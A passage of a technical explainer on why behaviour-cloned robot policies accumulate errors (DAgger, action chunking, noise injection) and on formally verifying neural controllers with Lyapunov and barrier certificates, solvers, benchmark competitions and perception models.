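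More varied recordings would fix this. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves a bound for policies that are linear apart from a constant offset. If the expert's states vary in every direction, with variance at least $\lambda_0$, then

$$\|\hat K - K^*\| \ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\lambda_0}},$$

where $\hat K$ and $K^*$ are the learned and expert gains and $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square training error. In the cart's recordings the states all lie on one line, so $\lambda_0 = 0$ and the bound gives no information about the gains.

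### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly errors can build up over a long task. Suppose each of $T$ steps costs between zero and one, and the clone disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ at the states the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\pi) \ \le\ J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

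One factor of $T$ arises because the clone has $T$ chances to make its first mistake. The other arises because that mistake may leave it in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run, where it may fail at every remaining step. With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step and no recovery, a clone fails on average for about half a step per run on a 100-step task and about 48 steps on a 1,000-step task. A task ten times longer therefore leads to almost a hundred times as many failed steps.

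The bound is a worst case. If a clone gets back on course after each mistake, its cost grows only in proportion to $T$. But *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the cost does grow quadratically in some problems, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

### Asking the expert about the learner's states

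The same paper introduced *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, which collects training data where the learner actually goes. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The learned policy performs the task, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the command the expert would have given.
3. The algorithm adds these labelled states to all the earlier data, trains a new policy, and returns to step 2.

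If the cart rolled past the goal under the cloned policy $u = e$, the driver would label those states with $-2e - 3v$. One such run would be enough to determine $a$, but the cart would hit the wall unless someone intervened.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were too similar to show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. With an earlier method that also trained on the learner's runs, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, a position missing from its training data. Policies trained with DAgger learned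 to get free, but even the best covered an average of only about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in a stage.

The theorem states that, after enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \ \le\ J(\pi^*) + u_{\max}\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the single policy that best fits the data from all $N$ rounds, and $u_{\max}$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u_{\max}$ is small and the cost grows only linearly with $T$. But near the cart's wall, one wrong action can make a crash unavoidable even for the expert, so $u_{\max}$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again.

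The theorem also assumes a training loss that is strongly convex in the policy's weights, which neural networks generally don't have. $J$ is an average over runs like those in training. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the resulting policy as robust to drift, but this robustness extends only to states that training runs reached. If no training run included a slope, the expert never labelled the states a slope would lead to.

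### Small errors in continuous actions

Ross and Bagnell's bound counts how often the learner picks the wrong action. That suits a game with a few buttons, but a motor command is a real number, and a learned command is almost always slightly wrong. What matters then is how the system treats small errors. If each step multiplies the existing deviation by $r$ and adds a new error $\delta$, the deviation after $T$ steps is

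$$\delta\,(1 + r + r^2 + \cdots + r^{T-1}).$$

| Factor per step | Deviation after 100 steps | Deviation after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $10\,\delta$ | $10\,\delta$ |
| 1.0 | $100\,\delta$ | $200\,\delta$ |
| 1.1 | $138{,}000\,\delta$ | $1.9$ billion $\delta$ |

If each step multiplies the existing deviation by 1.1 and adds a new error of a thousandth of a millimetre, the deviation reaches 14 centimetres after 100 steps. Halving the error per step delays this by only about seven steps, so better training is a poor remedy.

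With discrete actions the prospects are much better. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, summarise a 2024 result by Dylan Foster and colleagues. Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies. If the learner picks the candidate that makes $n$ complete demonstrations most likely, the expected loss of reward is at most of order

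$$\frac{T \log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

The chance that a run departs from the expert's at all is of order $\log|\Pi|/n$, however long the task is. This is consistent with the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound because a longer demonstration contains more examples, so for a fixed set of candidates the per-step error rate $\varepsilon$ falls as $T$ grows.

Foster's result depends on matching the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this is unrealistic for real-valued commands. In its example, a learner is given $n$ exact values of an unknown function whose slope never exceeds one. The learner can estimate the function to within about $1/n$, but in the worst case it has zero chance of getting the exact value at a new point. In Ross and Bagnell's bound, $\varepsilon$ would then be 1, and the bound would exceed the largest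 possible cost.

Many robot models round each command to the nearest of a fixed set of values. The learner can then match the expert's rounded command exactly, but the rounding error still passes through the robot's dynamics. Cao and Xie prove that the error's effect grows only polynomially with $T$ if the system is stable and the probabilities of the rounded actions change gradually with the state. With a deterministic policy that is smooth in the usual sense, the effect can still grow exponentially.

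### Exponential error in a stable system

The factor of 1.1 in the table might seem to require an unstable machine. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it does not. In their setting, the learner receives $n$ noiseless demonstrations of $T$ steps each from a deterministic expert. It doesn't know the dynamics $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$ and can't try anything out. They require a strong form of stability, in which any two runs satisfy

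$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \ \le\ C\rho^t\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|, \qquad \rho < 1.$$

The effect of any difference in the starting state or in a command therefore decays exponentially, both for the system alone and for the system under the expert's control.

Their main theorem is about policies that are smooth and either deterministic or random in a way that doesn't depend on the state. There is a family of such stable systems on which a learner can reach an error of order $\varepsilon_n = n^{-s/k}$ on the expert's own states, where $s$ and $k$ are constants that set how hard the expert is to learn. But whatever algorithm produced the policy, on at least one system in the family its extra cost in use is at least a constant times

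$$\min\left\{1.05^{\,T}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the policy can be. When $s = k$, doubling the number of demonstrations gains only about 14 more steps. The theorem covers behaviour cloning, and also methods that infer the expert's reward or apply reinforcement learning to the recordings, as long as they don't interact further with the system.

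The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. With one choice of the parameter in the paper, they are

$$\text{A:}\quad z^+ = 1.4z + 0.6y + u_1, \qquad y^+ = -0.6z + 0.2y + u_2,$$
$$\text{B:}\quad z^+ = -0.9z + 0.6y + u_1, \qquad y^+ = 0.2y + u_2.$$

Both systems settle to zero without control. The expert for A uses $u_1 = -1.4z - 0.6y$ and $u_2 = 0.6z$, and the expert for B uses $u_1 = 0.9z - 0.6y$ and $u_2 = 0$. Each expert brings $z$ to zero in one step. If the demonstrations start with $z = 0$, $z stays at zero, and the recorded controls in both systems are $u_1 = -0.6y$ and $u_2 = 0$.

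A learner that copies this has $u_1 = az - 0.6y$, with nothing in the data to determine $a$. The deviation then follows

$$z^+ = (1.4 + a)\,z \ \text{ in A}, \qquad z^+ = (a - 0.9)\,z \ \text{ in B}.$$

The deviation shrinks in A only if $a$ is between $-2.4$ and $-0.4$, and in B only if $a$ is between $-0.1$ and $1.9$. No value of $a$ makes it shrink in both. The best compromise, $a = -0.25$, lets the deviation grow by 15% per step in either system. Both systems would be stable with the motors off, but that would not imitate the expert.

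The full proof also needs a source for the first deviation. Simchowitz and colleagues add a separate region of starting states, where the expert follows a nonlinear function that the demonstrations can't fully determine. The learner's small error there becomes the initial $z$.

The result is worse if the system can be unstable without control. With enough state variables, the error can then grow like $2^T\varepsilon_n$ for every policy, including random policies and those with memory. These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee from demonstrations alone, even for systems with excellent stability. They use systems built for the purpose, so they don't show that a typical robot arm behaves this way.

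This argument depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. A learner who knew that the system was A could restrict the choice to policies that stabilise A, and errors would no longer compound. A model therefore supplies information that the demonstrations lack.

### Ways around the theorem

Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to $T$ if the expert stabilises the system and the expert's states have a smooth probability density spread over the whole space.

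A less restricted policy can also help. Suppose a deviation follows $x^+ = \pm\rho x + u$, where $\rho > 1$ is known but the sign isn't. No smooth function of $x$ alone can stabilise both cases. A policy that alternates between $u = \rho x$ and $u = -\rho x$ brings $x$ to zero within two steps, because one of the two commands cancels the $\pm\rho x$ term. A policy with memory can infer the sign from how $x$ responds to a command.

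Choosing between the two commands at random works less well. With $\rho = 1.1$, the deviation is zero after ten steps in all but one run in 1,024, but in that run it is about 2,700 times its original size. An engineer who tested a hundred runs would probably see no failure and conclude that the policy was excellent.

Simchowitz and colleagues also ran experiments on a stable system from their proof. As training continued, the clone's error on held-out expert data fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. Purely random commands did better than every learned policy, because the system settles on its own. More complex policies did better than plain cloning, including *diffusion policies*, which start from random noise and refine it in steps into a command.

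Engineers usually choose diffusion policies because these can represent several ways of doing a task. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy trained to minimise squared error tends to output the average, which points into the obstacle, whereas a diffusion policy can pick one side. The experiment suggests that diffusion policies may also help when a single expert does the task in only one way. But the experiment was run in simulation, and Simchowitz and colleagues note that an earlier guarantee for such policies needed additional stabilising controllers and specially augmented data.

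### Action chunking

Reacting less often can also help, because a learned policy's feedback can amplify errors when it is wrong. A *chunking* policy predicts several commands at once and carries them out without measuring the state in between. Control engineers would normally advise against this, because feedback normally corrects errors.

Suppose the true system is A, but the learner has fitted the expert for B. If the learner reacts at every step, the deviation $z$ grows by a factor of 2.3 per step. If it plans a chunk of steps by simulating B, it makes one wrong push and then stops, because $z$ stays at zero in the simulation after that push. Since A settles by itself, the effect of the push fades. The deviation about triples at first, but after 20 steps it is down to 38% of its starting size. It shrinks from one chunk to the next if chunks are at least 15 steps long, and grows if they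 are shorter.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that, if the real system is stable without control and the action chunks are long enough, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants. The theorem also assumes that the learned policy would stabilise some simulated system, which need not resemble the real one. The paper lists this assumption as a limitation because ordinary training doesn't enforce it.

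In a simulated test, a robot arm had to hang up a tool. Executing slightly longer chunks of commands sharply raised its success rate. Predicting many commands but executing only the first did not give the same benefit, so the gain came from not reacting to new observations during a chunk. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, chunking severely hurt performance.

The difference is that the arm's policy set target positions, and a hand-designed controller corrected the arm's motion toward them many times a second. That inner loop made the system the policy controlled stable. Half-Cheetah has no such loop. Neither does the cart, which keeps rolling when its motor is off, so the chunking theorem doesn't apply to it. Chunking also delays the response to anything unexpected. A robot that runs chunks of 20 commands at ten per second can't respond to a gust for up to two seconds.

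*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses robots whose inner loop acts like the spring and damper described earlier. In the standard model, random errors in the policy's commands cause larger position errors when the spring is stiffer and smaller ones when the damping is stronger. An engineer who compares policies only by their error on recorded data can therefore choose the wrong stiffness or damping.

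### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Chunking doesn't help if the machine is unstable without control, and the $2^T$ result rules out any remedy that changes only the training method, so the demonstrations themselves have to change. Zhang and colleagues study a simple way to change them. The system adds random noise to each of the expert's commands before carrying it out, but records the command the expert intended. The expert then has to correct the resulting deviations, so the data includes these corrections.

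Noise in the acceleration would push the cart off the line $v = -e$. If the cart were rolling 1 cm/s too fast, the driver would brake 0.02 m/s² harder than under the velocity-only rule $u = -v$, which also fits the original recordings, and that difference determines $a$.

The noise needn't explore every direction. A learner's errors enter through the motors, and so does the noise, so it pushes the system most strongly in the directions where errors would grow fastest. For smooth systems that the expert stabilises, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in use is at most of order

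$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2} \times \text{the error on the demonstrations},$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, up to a limit set by how smooth the system and policies are. Half the demonstrations should be free of noise, because disturbed runs drift away from the expert's normal path and the learner needs data there too.

In simulations of Half-Cheetah and a humanoid, adding noise to the expert's commands while recording the intended ones worked about as well as DAgger, without asking the expert what to do in situations the learner reached. Recording the noisy commands instead ruined performance when the noise was strong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. They can also be dangerous near a wall, where a safety guarantee is most needed.

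### What the demonstrations leave out

Even a perfect imitator can copy only what the expert did in the situations the expert encountered. People who demonstrate a task try to do it well, so their recordings contain few mistakes or recoveries and usually no crashes. Recordings of the cart stopping one metre from the wall don't show whether the driver was avoiding the wall or aiming for a mark on the track. These two goals would require different commands if someone moved the wall two metres closer.

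Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) noted in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* that imitation-learning algorithms had no way to include an explicit safety requirement, even when the engineer had a model of the system. In their method, a model-based safety controller overrides the policy when it predicts a violation, and the policy then trains on the corrected runs. They repeat this until the overrides stop or they reach a set number of rounds. A series of trials without overrides raises confidence in the policy but doesn't prove that it is safe.

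Bounding the imitation error at every state could give a proof. Suppose the expert is the cart controller $u = -e - v$ and the motor has no limit. If a clone's command were within 0.05 m/s² of the expert's at every state, the difference would act like a push no stronger than the slope considered earlier, so the same 18-centimetre bound on the lasting error would hold. Behaviour cloning gives no such bound because it measures the average error at recorded states, while the proof requires a limit on the largest error over every state the cart could reach.

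## Can a trained neural network be proved safe and convergent?

Computation can sometimes bound a clone's error at every state the cart could reach, which measuring the error at recorded states can't do. A trained network is an explicit formula with fixed weights. If the designer also has a model of the machine, the closed loop is a known function, and a computer can try to check a Lyapunov or barrier function over a whole region. The amount of computation required limits what these checks can cover. Robots that steer by camera are also hard to check because nobody has a full model of the images their networks will receive.

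### What lies between the samples

Take a machine with a single state that obeys $x^+ = 1.2x + u$, where $x^+$ is the next state and the goal is zero. Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. The policy $u = -x$ gives $x^+ = 0.2x$, which removes 80% of the remaining distance at every step. Suppose that training instead produces

$$u = -x + 250\,\big[\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.501) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.505) + \mathrm{relu}(x - 0.509)\big],$$

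where $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is the *rectified linear unit*, a very common type of artificial neuron. The bracket is zero except between 0.501 and 0.509. A test at every hundredth from −1 to 1 therefore finds $x^+ = 0.2x$ at all 201 points. But from $x = 0.505$ the next state is 1.1, which is unsafe if the forbidden states begin at 1. The million sampled states in Long and colleagues' cart-pole test leave the same kind of gap.

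Samples can support a proof if the designer also knows how fast the function can change. Without the spike, the policy is a network of two neurons, $u = -\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$. Its weights limit the change in $u$ to 2 per unit of $x$, so $|x^+| - |x|$ changes by at most $1.2 + 2 + 1 = 4.2$ per unit. Every state is within 0.005 of a sample, so $|x^+| - |x|$ is at most 0.021 higher there than at the sample. At each sample, the distance shrinks by $0.8|x|$, which is more than 0.021 from $|x| = 0.03$ outwards. The 201 samples therefore prove that the distance shrinks at every state with $0.03 \le |x| \le 1$. With the spike, the weights allow slopes of about 1,000, which are too steep for the same samples to give a proof.

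This method needs a grid of samples, so, like grid-based reachability, it is practical only for a few state variables.

### Train, search, add, repeat

Most methods train on a modest number of samples and leave the rest of the region to a solver. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes this as a loop between a learner that guesses a certificate and a verifier that checks it:

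1. The learner trains a policy and a certificate network on sampled states, with a penalty for each violated condition.
2. The verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the data and trains again.
4. If it proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid and the loop stops.

The name for this is *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. Some tools take a finished policy and train only the certificate. Hyperlyve, the tool by Yarbrough and colleagues, works this way. For a closed loop $\dot x = f(x)$ and sampled states $x_1, \dots, x_N$, its learner minimises

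$$V(0)^2 + \frac1N\sum_i \phi\big(-V(x_i)\big) + \frac{1.5}{N}\sum_i \phi\big(\nabla V(x_i)\cdot f(x_i)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is close to zero for clearly negative numbers and grows for positive ones. The three terms penalise violations of Lyapunov's conditions.

Counterexamples become rarer as training proceeds. For a robot arm with two joints, an early candidate violated the conditions in 545 separate parts of the region, and a late one violated them in a single part. Hyperlyve found that violation in 13 seconds. A leading general-purpose verifier, α,β-CROWN, took 53 minutes, and another, Vibecheck, didn't find it within an hour.

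Joint training often fails from a random start, because a random policy may make the closed loop unstable. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, therefore begin with a model-based controller. They train the policy to copy a linear quadratic regulator, then train a certificate for that policy, and only then train both together. One of their certificate networks also has a structure that makes it positive away from the goal whatever its weights:

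$$V(x) = \tfrac12\|G(x) - G(0)\|^2, \qquad \|G(x) - G(x')\| \ge \mu\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The network $G$ keeps different states apart, so $V$ is at least $\tfrac12\mu^2\|x\|^2$. The verifier then only has to check that $V$ decreases.

The loop may never finish. A counterexample shows that the current certificate is wrong, but the policy may still be good. If the loop runs out of time, the designer may not know whether the policy is unstable, the certificate network is too small or the solver is too slow.

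### Two neurons and two cases

The two-neuron policy shows what a verifier has to do. The simplest approach passes intervals through the network. If $x$ is in $[-1, 1]$, each neuron outputs something in $[0, 1]$, so $u$ is in $[-1, 1]$. Since $1.2x$ is in $[-1.2, 1.2]$, the result is

$$x^+ \in [-2.2,\ 2.2].$$

This doesn't even prove that the state stays in $[-1, 1]$. Interval arithmetic treats $1.2x$ and $u$ as independent, although both depend on the same $x$, so it allows for $x = 1$ in one term and $x = -1$ in the other.

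Splitting the region at zero helps only if the calculation also keeps the linear terms. Intervals alone would still give only $[-1, 1.2]$ for $x^+$ on the right half. With the linear terms, the first neuron outputs $x$ and the second outputs zero when $x \ge 0$, so $u = -x$ and $x^+ = 0.2x$. When $x \le 0$, the second neuron is active instead of the first, and the result is again $x^+ = 0.2x$. The distance $|x|$ therefore falls by 80% at every step, which proves convergence.

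There is also a compromise that needs no split. On $[-1, 1]$, $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ lies below the line $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12$ and above the line $sx$ for any slope $s$ between 0 and 1. Replacing the neurons with such lines gives

$$x^+ \le (0.7 - s)\,x + 0.5.$$

With $s = 0.7$ the bound is 0.5, and by symmetry $x^+ \ge -0.5$. This proves that the state stays in $[-1, 1]$, but not that a state at 0.1 moves closer to zero.

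Each neuron that can switch on or off within the region may double the number of cases, so $n$ neurons can give up to $2^n$. With few state variables, geometry keeps the number lower. Each neuron in a single hidden layer cuts a $d$-dimensional state space along one flat surface, and $n$ such cuts produce at most

$$\binom n0 + \binom n1 + \cdots + \binom nd$$

pieces. Thirty neurons have about a billion on-off patterns, but they cut a plane into at most 466 pieces. In ten dimensions the limit is about 53 million.

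Trained networks can have far fewer pieces than such limits allow. Yarbrough and colleagues counted 734 for a lunar-lander policy with eight inputs and 128 neurons. Another policy with eight inputs and 512 neurons had 6.4 million pieces, and Hyperlyve listed them in under 16 minutes. This produced only the list of pieces, not a stability proof.

### Four ways to search a region

*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) expresses the question as a logical formula. The solver searches for a state that violates the condition, and the answer "unsatisfiable" means that none exists. Some solvers accept sines and exponentials as well as polynomials, but they slow down quickly as formulas grow. One of them, dReal, can also return "δ-satisfiable", which means that a slightly loosened version of the formula has a solution. That answer neither proves nor refutes the original condition.

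*Mixed-integer programming* gives each undecided neuron a yes-or-no variable. If the neuron's input $y$ is between $-1$ and 1, its output $z$ satisfies

$$y = z - s, \qquad 0 \le z \le a, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1 - a, \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $z = y$, and $a = 0$ forces $z = 0$, so the encoding is exact. An optimiser then searches for the largest increase in $V$. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use this encoding for the networks but replace the machine's nonlinear equations with linear upper and lower bounds on each of many small cells. A cell can therefore fail the check merely because those bounds are too loose.

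*Bound propagation with branch and bound* pushes linear bounds like the lines above through the whole network. If the resulting bounds are too loose, the tool splits the region or a neuron into cases and recomputes them. α,β-CROWN tunes slopes such as $s$ automatically and processes many cases at once on a graphics card.

*Region enumeration* lists every piece on which the certificate network is linear. A linear function has its minimum over a piece at a corner, so the verifier can check positivity by evaluating $V$ at the corners. The gradient of $V$ is a constant vector $g$ on each piece, so the verifier only has to bound $g \cdot f(x)$. Hyperlyve does this for many pieces in parallel.

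Yarbrough and colleagues measured the times in the table, which cover the whole loop, including training, with a limit of one hour per run. FOSSIL and LyZNet use SMT, and the two-stage method that Haoyu Li and colleagues published in 2025 uses α,β-CROWN.

| System | State variables | Neurons in the controller | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Li and colleagues | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 12 | 703 s | 318 s | 595 s | 11 s |
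| Lorenz system | 3 | No controller | Timeout | 251 s | 425 s | 43 s |
| Two-joint arm | 4 | 256 | Timeout | Timeout | No usable result | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic model | 10 | No controller | Timeout | Not tried | Not applicable | 77 s |

The ten-variable system is an epidemic model with no neural controller, so that result is less relevant to robots than it looks. The largest system with a neural controller is the arm, which took 53 minutes. The comparison between tools is also inexact because they use different certificate networks and certify different regions.

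### Why no solver is fast on every problem

A computer can quickly confirm that a certificate fails at a given state by evaluating the condition there. Problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof of this kind form the class co-NP. In November 2026 Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking whether a ReLU network is positive away from the goal and checking whether it decreases along the system's paths are both co-NP-complete, meaning that they are as hard as any problem in the class. A method that solved every instance of either problem quickly would imply P = NP.

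Their proof for the decrease condition starts from a problem that Murty and Kabadi showed to be NP-complete in 1987: does a quadratic function $G$ reach zero or more anywhere in a region with flat sides? The proof builds a system whose velocity components add up to $G$, and a network with gradient $(1, \dots, 1)$ on that region. Then

$$\nabla V \cdot f = f_1 + \cdots + f_p = G,$$

so a fast verifier would also solve the 1987 problem. A single linear piece of the network is enough for this construction. The difficulty therefore comes from the machine's dynamics and would remain even if the network had very few neurons. Positivity is different, because it becomes easy once someone supplies the corners of every piece. There the cost lies in finding the pieces.

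Membership in co-NP also requires that a computer can check a violating state exactly, and it is less clear that this is possible when the equations contain sines. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* notes that verification over an unbounded state space is undecidable with sine or tanh terms, meaning no algorithm can settle every case, so its solver works on a bounded region.

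These results concern the worst case, which designers can often avoid by training networks that are easy to verify. The difficulty can depend even on how a network is written. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's *ReluSplitter* rewrites a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify.

### Large networks or large regions

An annual competition compares these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN won by settling 3,164 of them, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. It had also won the previous year, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The tool's developers said then that a new way of trimming cases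 had more than halved the time for neural Lyapunov problems.

Network size alone is a misleading guide to what can be proved about a controller. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, but its problems involve checking whether small changes to the pixels of one image can change its label, and in some of them only one pixel changes. A stability or safety proof has to cover a whole region of states. The competition's *cersyve* problems require this for control tasks, with the dynamics, policy and certificate joined into one network. They have two to six state variables and only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

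Image networks can also be hard to verify. One set of problems came from six image classifiers trained to be robust. When the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about these classifiers, it failed to resolve 2,994 within the limit of 1,000 seconds per question.

The tools also make mistakes. In the main track, one tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, another gave 58, and the winner gave one such answer. Wrongly reporting that a property is proved is worse than timing out, so the rules deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one. Ladner and colleagues want the competition eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check.

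### What a finished certificate covers

A certificate that $V$ falls throughout a box doesn't prove that every path that starts in the box converges. For the Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system described earlier, Yarbrough and colleagues certified a network on the box where both variables lie between −10 and 10. But the path from $(1, 10)$ goes far outside the box before it returns. The certificate can't prove that this path converges, because they checked $V$ only inside the box. They describe the whole box as certified, which is right for the Lyapunov conditions but too strong for convergence.

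Ledesma Martin and Pauli show how to find the part of the checked region where the guarantee holds. For a system that moves in steps, they find the smallest value $c^*$ of $V$ among the states outside the region that the system could reach from inside it in one step. As with the cart's sublevel set, a path that starts in the part of the region where $V < c^*$ can't leave that part. If that part also contains no forbidden state, one certificate proves both safety and convergence.

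Most tools also leave a region around the goal unverified, because the decrease in $V$ shrinks to zero there and rounding errors hide it. Hyperlyve leaves out a box that extends one millionth of a unit from the goal in each direction, FOSSIL a radius of about 0.0001, and LyZNet about 0.01. The resulting proof shows that the system gets close to the goal, which may be enough for a robot, but it doesn't establish asymptotic stability. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* covers the missing region by using a linear approximation of the dynamics near the goal and the solver everywhere else.

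### When the model is learned too

The solver also needs equations for the machine. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, showed how to get a certificate when part of the equations is learned from data. They fitted a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the next state with an error band that is narrow near the data and wider elsewhere. The Lyapunov function has to fall even for the worst next state in the band. They checked this on a grid, with an extra margin for the gaps between grid points, as in the 201-sample example. The system collects new data only where the current certificate shows that it's safe.

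Suppose that the learned model of the one-state machine predicts $x^+ = 0.2x$, and that the robot has data up to a distance of 0.3 from the goal. The error is at most 0.02 there, and the bound grows by 2 for each unit further out. The distance $|x|$ is sure to fall if

$$0.2|x| + 0.02 + 2\,(|x| - 0.3) < |x|,$$

which holds up to $|x| = 0.48$. The robot can therefore safely explore that far. If it does, and the new data reduce the error to 0.02 up to 0.48, the certified distance grows to 0.78. Another round covers the whole range up to 1. Within 0.025 of the goal the error is too large for the distance to be sure to fall, but the state can't leave that small interval.

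In a simulation, Berkenkamp and colleagues improved a neural policy for an inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall during learning. The method needs an initial policy that is safe near the goal, and it can handle only a few state variables because it uses a grid of states. The guarantee holds with high probability if the true dynamics are as smooth as the designer assumed. The data can't confirm that assumption, because the dynamics could change suddenly between the measured states.

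*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* instead assumes that the designer can list the functions that might appear in the equations, such as $x$, $x^3$ and $\sin x$. The data then determine their coefficients. If the data contain bounded errors, many sets of coefficients fit, and the certificate must hold for all of them. The proof no longer applies if the real machine has a term that isn't on the list.

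### Language models that propose certificates

A certificate can be a formula instead of a neural network. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model to propose one, along with a policy if the machine has a motor. The model doesn't have to be reliable, because SMT solvers or the proof assistant Lean check every condition. Failed checks go back to the model as hints for its next attempt.

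In one example the system has two state variables, starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred at $(2, 2)$. The model proposed

$$h = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2, \qquad u_0 = -\frac{x_1}{1 + x_1^2}, \qquad u_1 = -\frac{x_2}{1 + x_2^2}.$$

SMT solvers confirmed that the commands respect the motor limits, that every start has $h \ge 0$ and that the disc lies where $h < 0$. The last condition, that $h$ increases everywhere on the circle $h = 0$, contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out. A language model then wrote a Lean proof. Its first two attempts failed, but the third, which used the error messages, proved that $\dot h \ge 0.3$ on the whole circle.

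The full method certified 81 of 105 test systems. A single proposal with no feedback certified 63, and the full loop certified 57 with only SMT and 60 with only Lean. Five earlier methods had certified 19 systems under their own rules, some of which allowed a tolerance or left out a region around the goal. Only 11 of those certificates met the exact conditions.

These results show that a language model can do much of the hard work of finding Lyapunov and barrier functions. They don't show that anyone can certify a large trained policy this way, because the policies here are short formulas that suit the checker. Most of the systems are also small, and only 25 of the 105 have five or more state variables.

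### No agreed model of what a camera sees

So far the policy has received the state itself. Suppose instead that the cart near the wall has a camera, and a network estimates its position from the image. For the policy $u = -e - v$ with no motor limit, a position error of up to 5 centimetres acts like a push of up to 0.05 m/s². If the velocity reading is exact, the earlier 18-centimetre bound on the lasting error applies. The proof then needs only one fact about the network:

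$$\text{for every image the camera can take at position } p, \text{ the estimate is within 5 cm of } p.$$

A verifier can't check this, because nobody can define the set of images the camera could produce. The same position produces different images when the light changes, the lens gets dirty, a new poster goes up on the wall or a person walks past. A faster solver doesn't help, because it would still need that set to be defined first.

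Researchers replace the real set of images with one they can define mathematically, most commonly all images that differ from a recorded image by at most a small amount in each pixel. This set excludes ordinary changes such as shadows, which can alter many pixels by a large amount, and includes noise patterns that no camera is likely to produce.

The *MetaRoom* problems in the 2026 competition are closer to robotics. They use a detailed 3D scan of a room to calculate how the image changes when the camera moves. But the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, and the scan doesn't cover furniture that someone moves later.

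Another approach is to train a second network to generate the images. The competition's *LinearizeNN* problems concern a controller that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The image generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and controller together form a network with four inputs, which is small enough to verify. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to a snowy taxiway if the generator can't produce images of snow.

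### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof from controllers to AI systems in general, using three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. For the cart, these would be the equations of motion with their disturbance bounds, the rule $p \ge 0$, and the solver. The proposal also allows weaker versions of each part.

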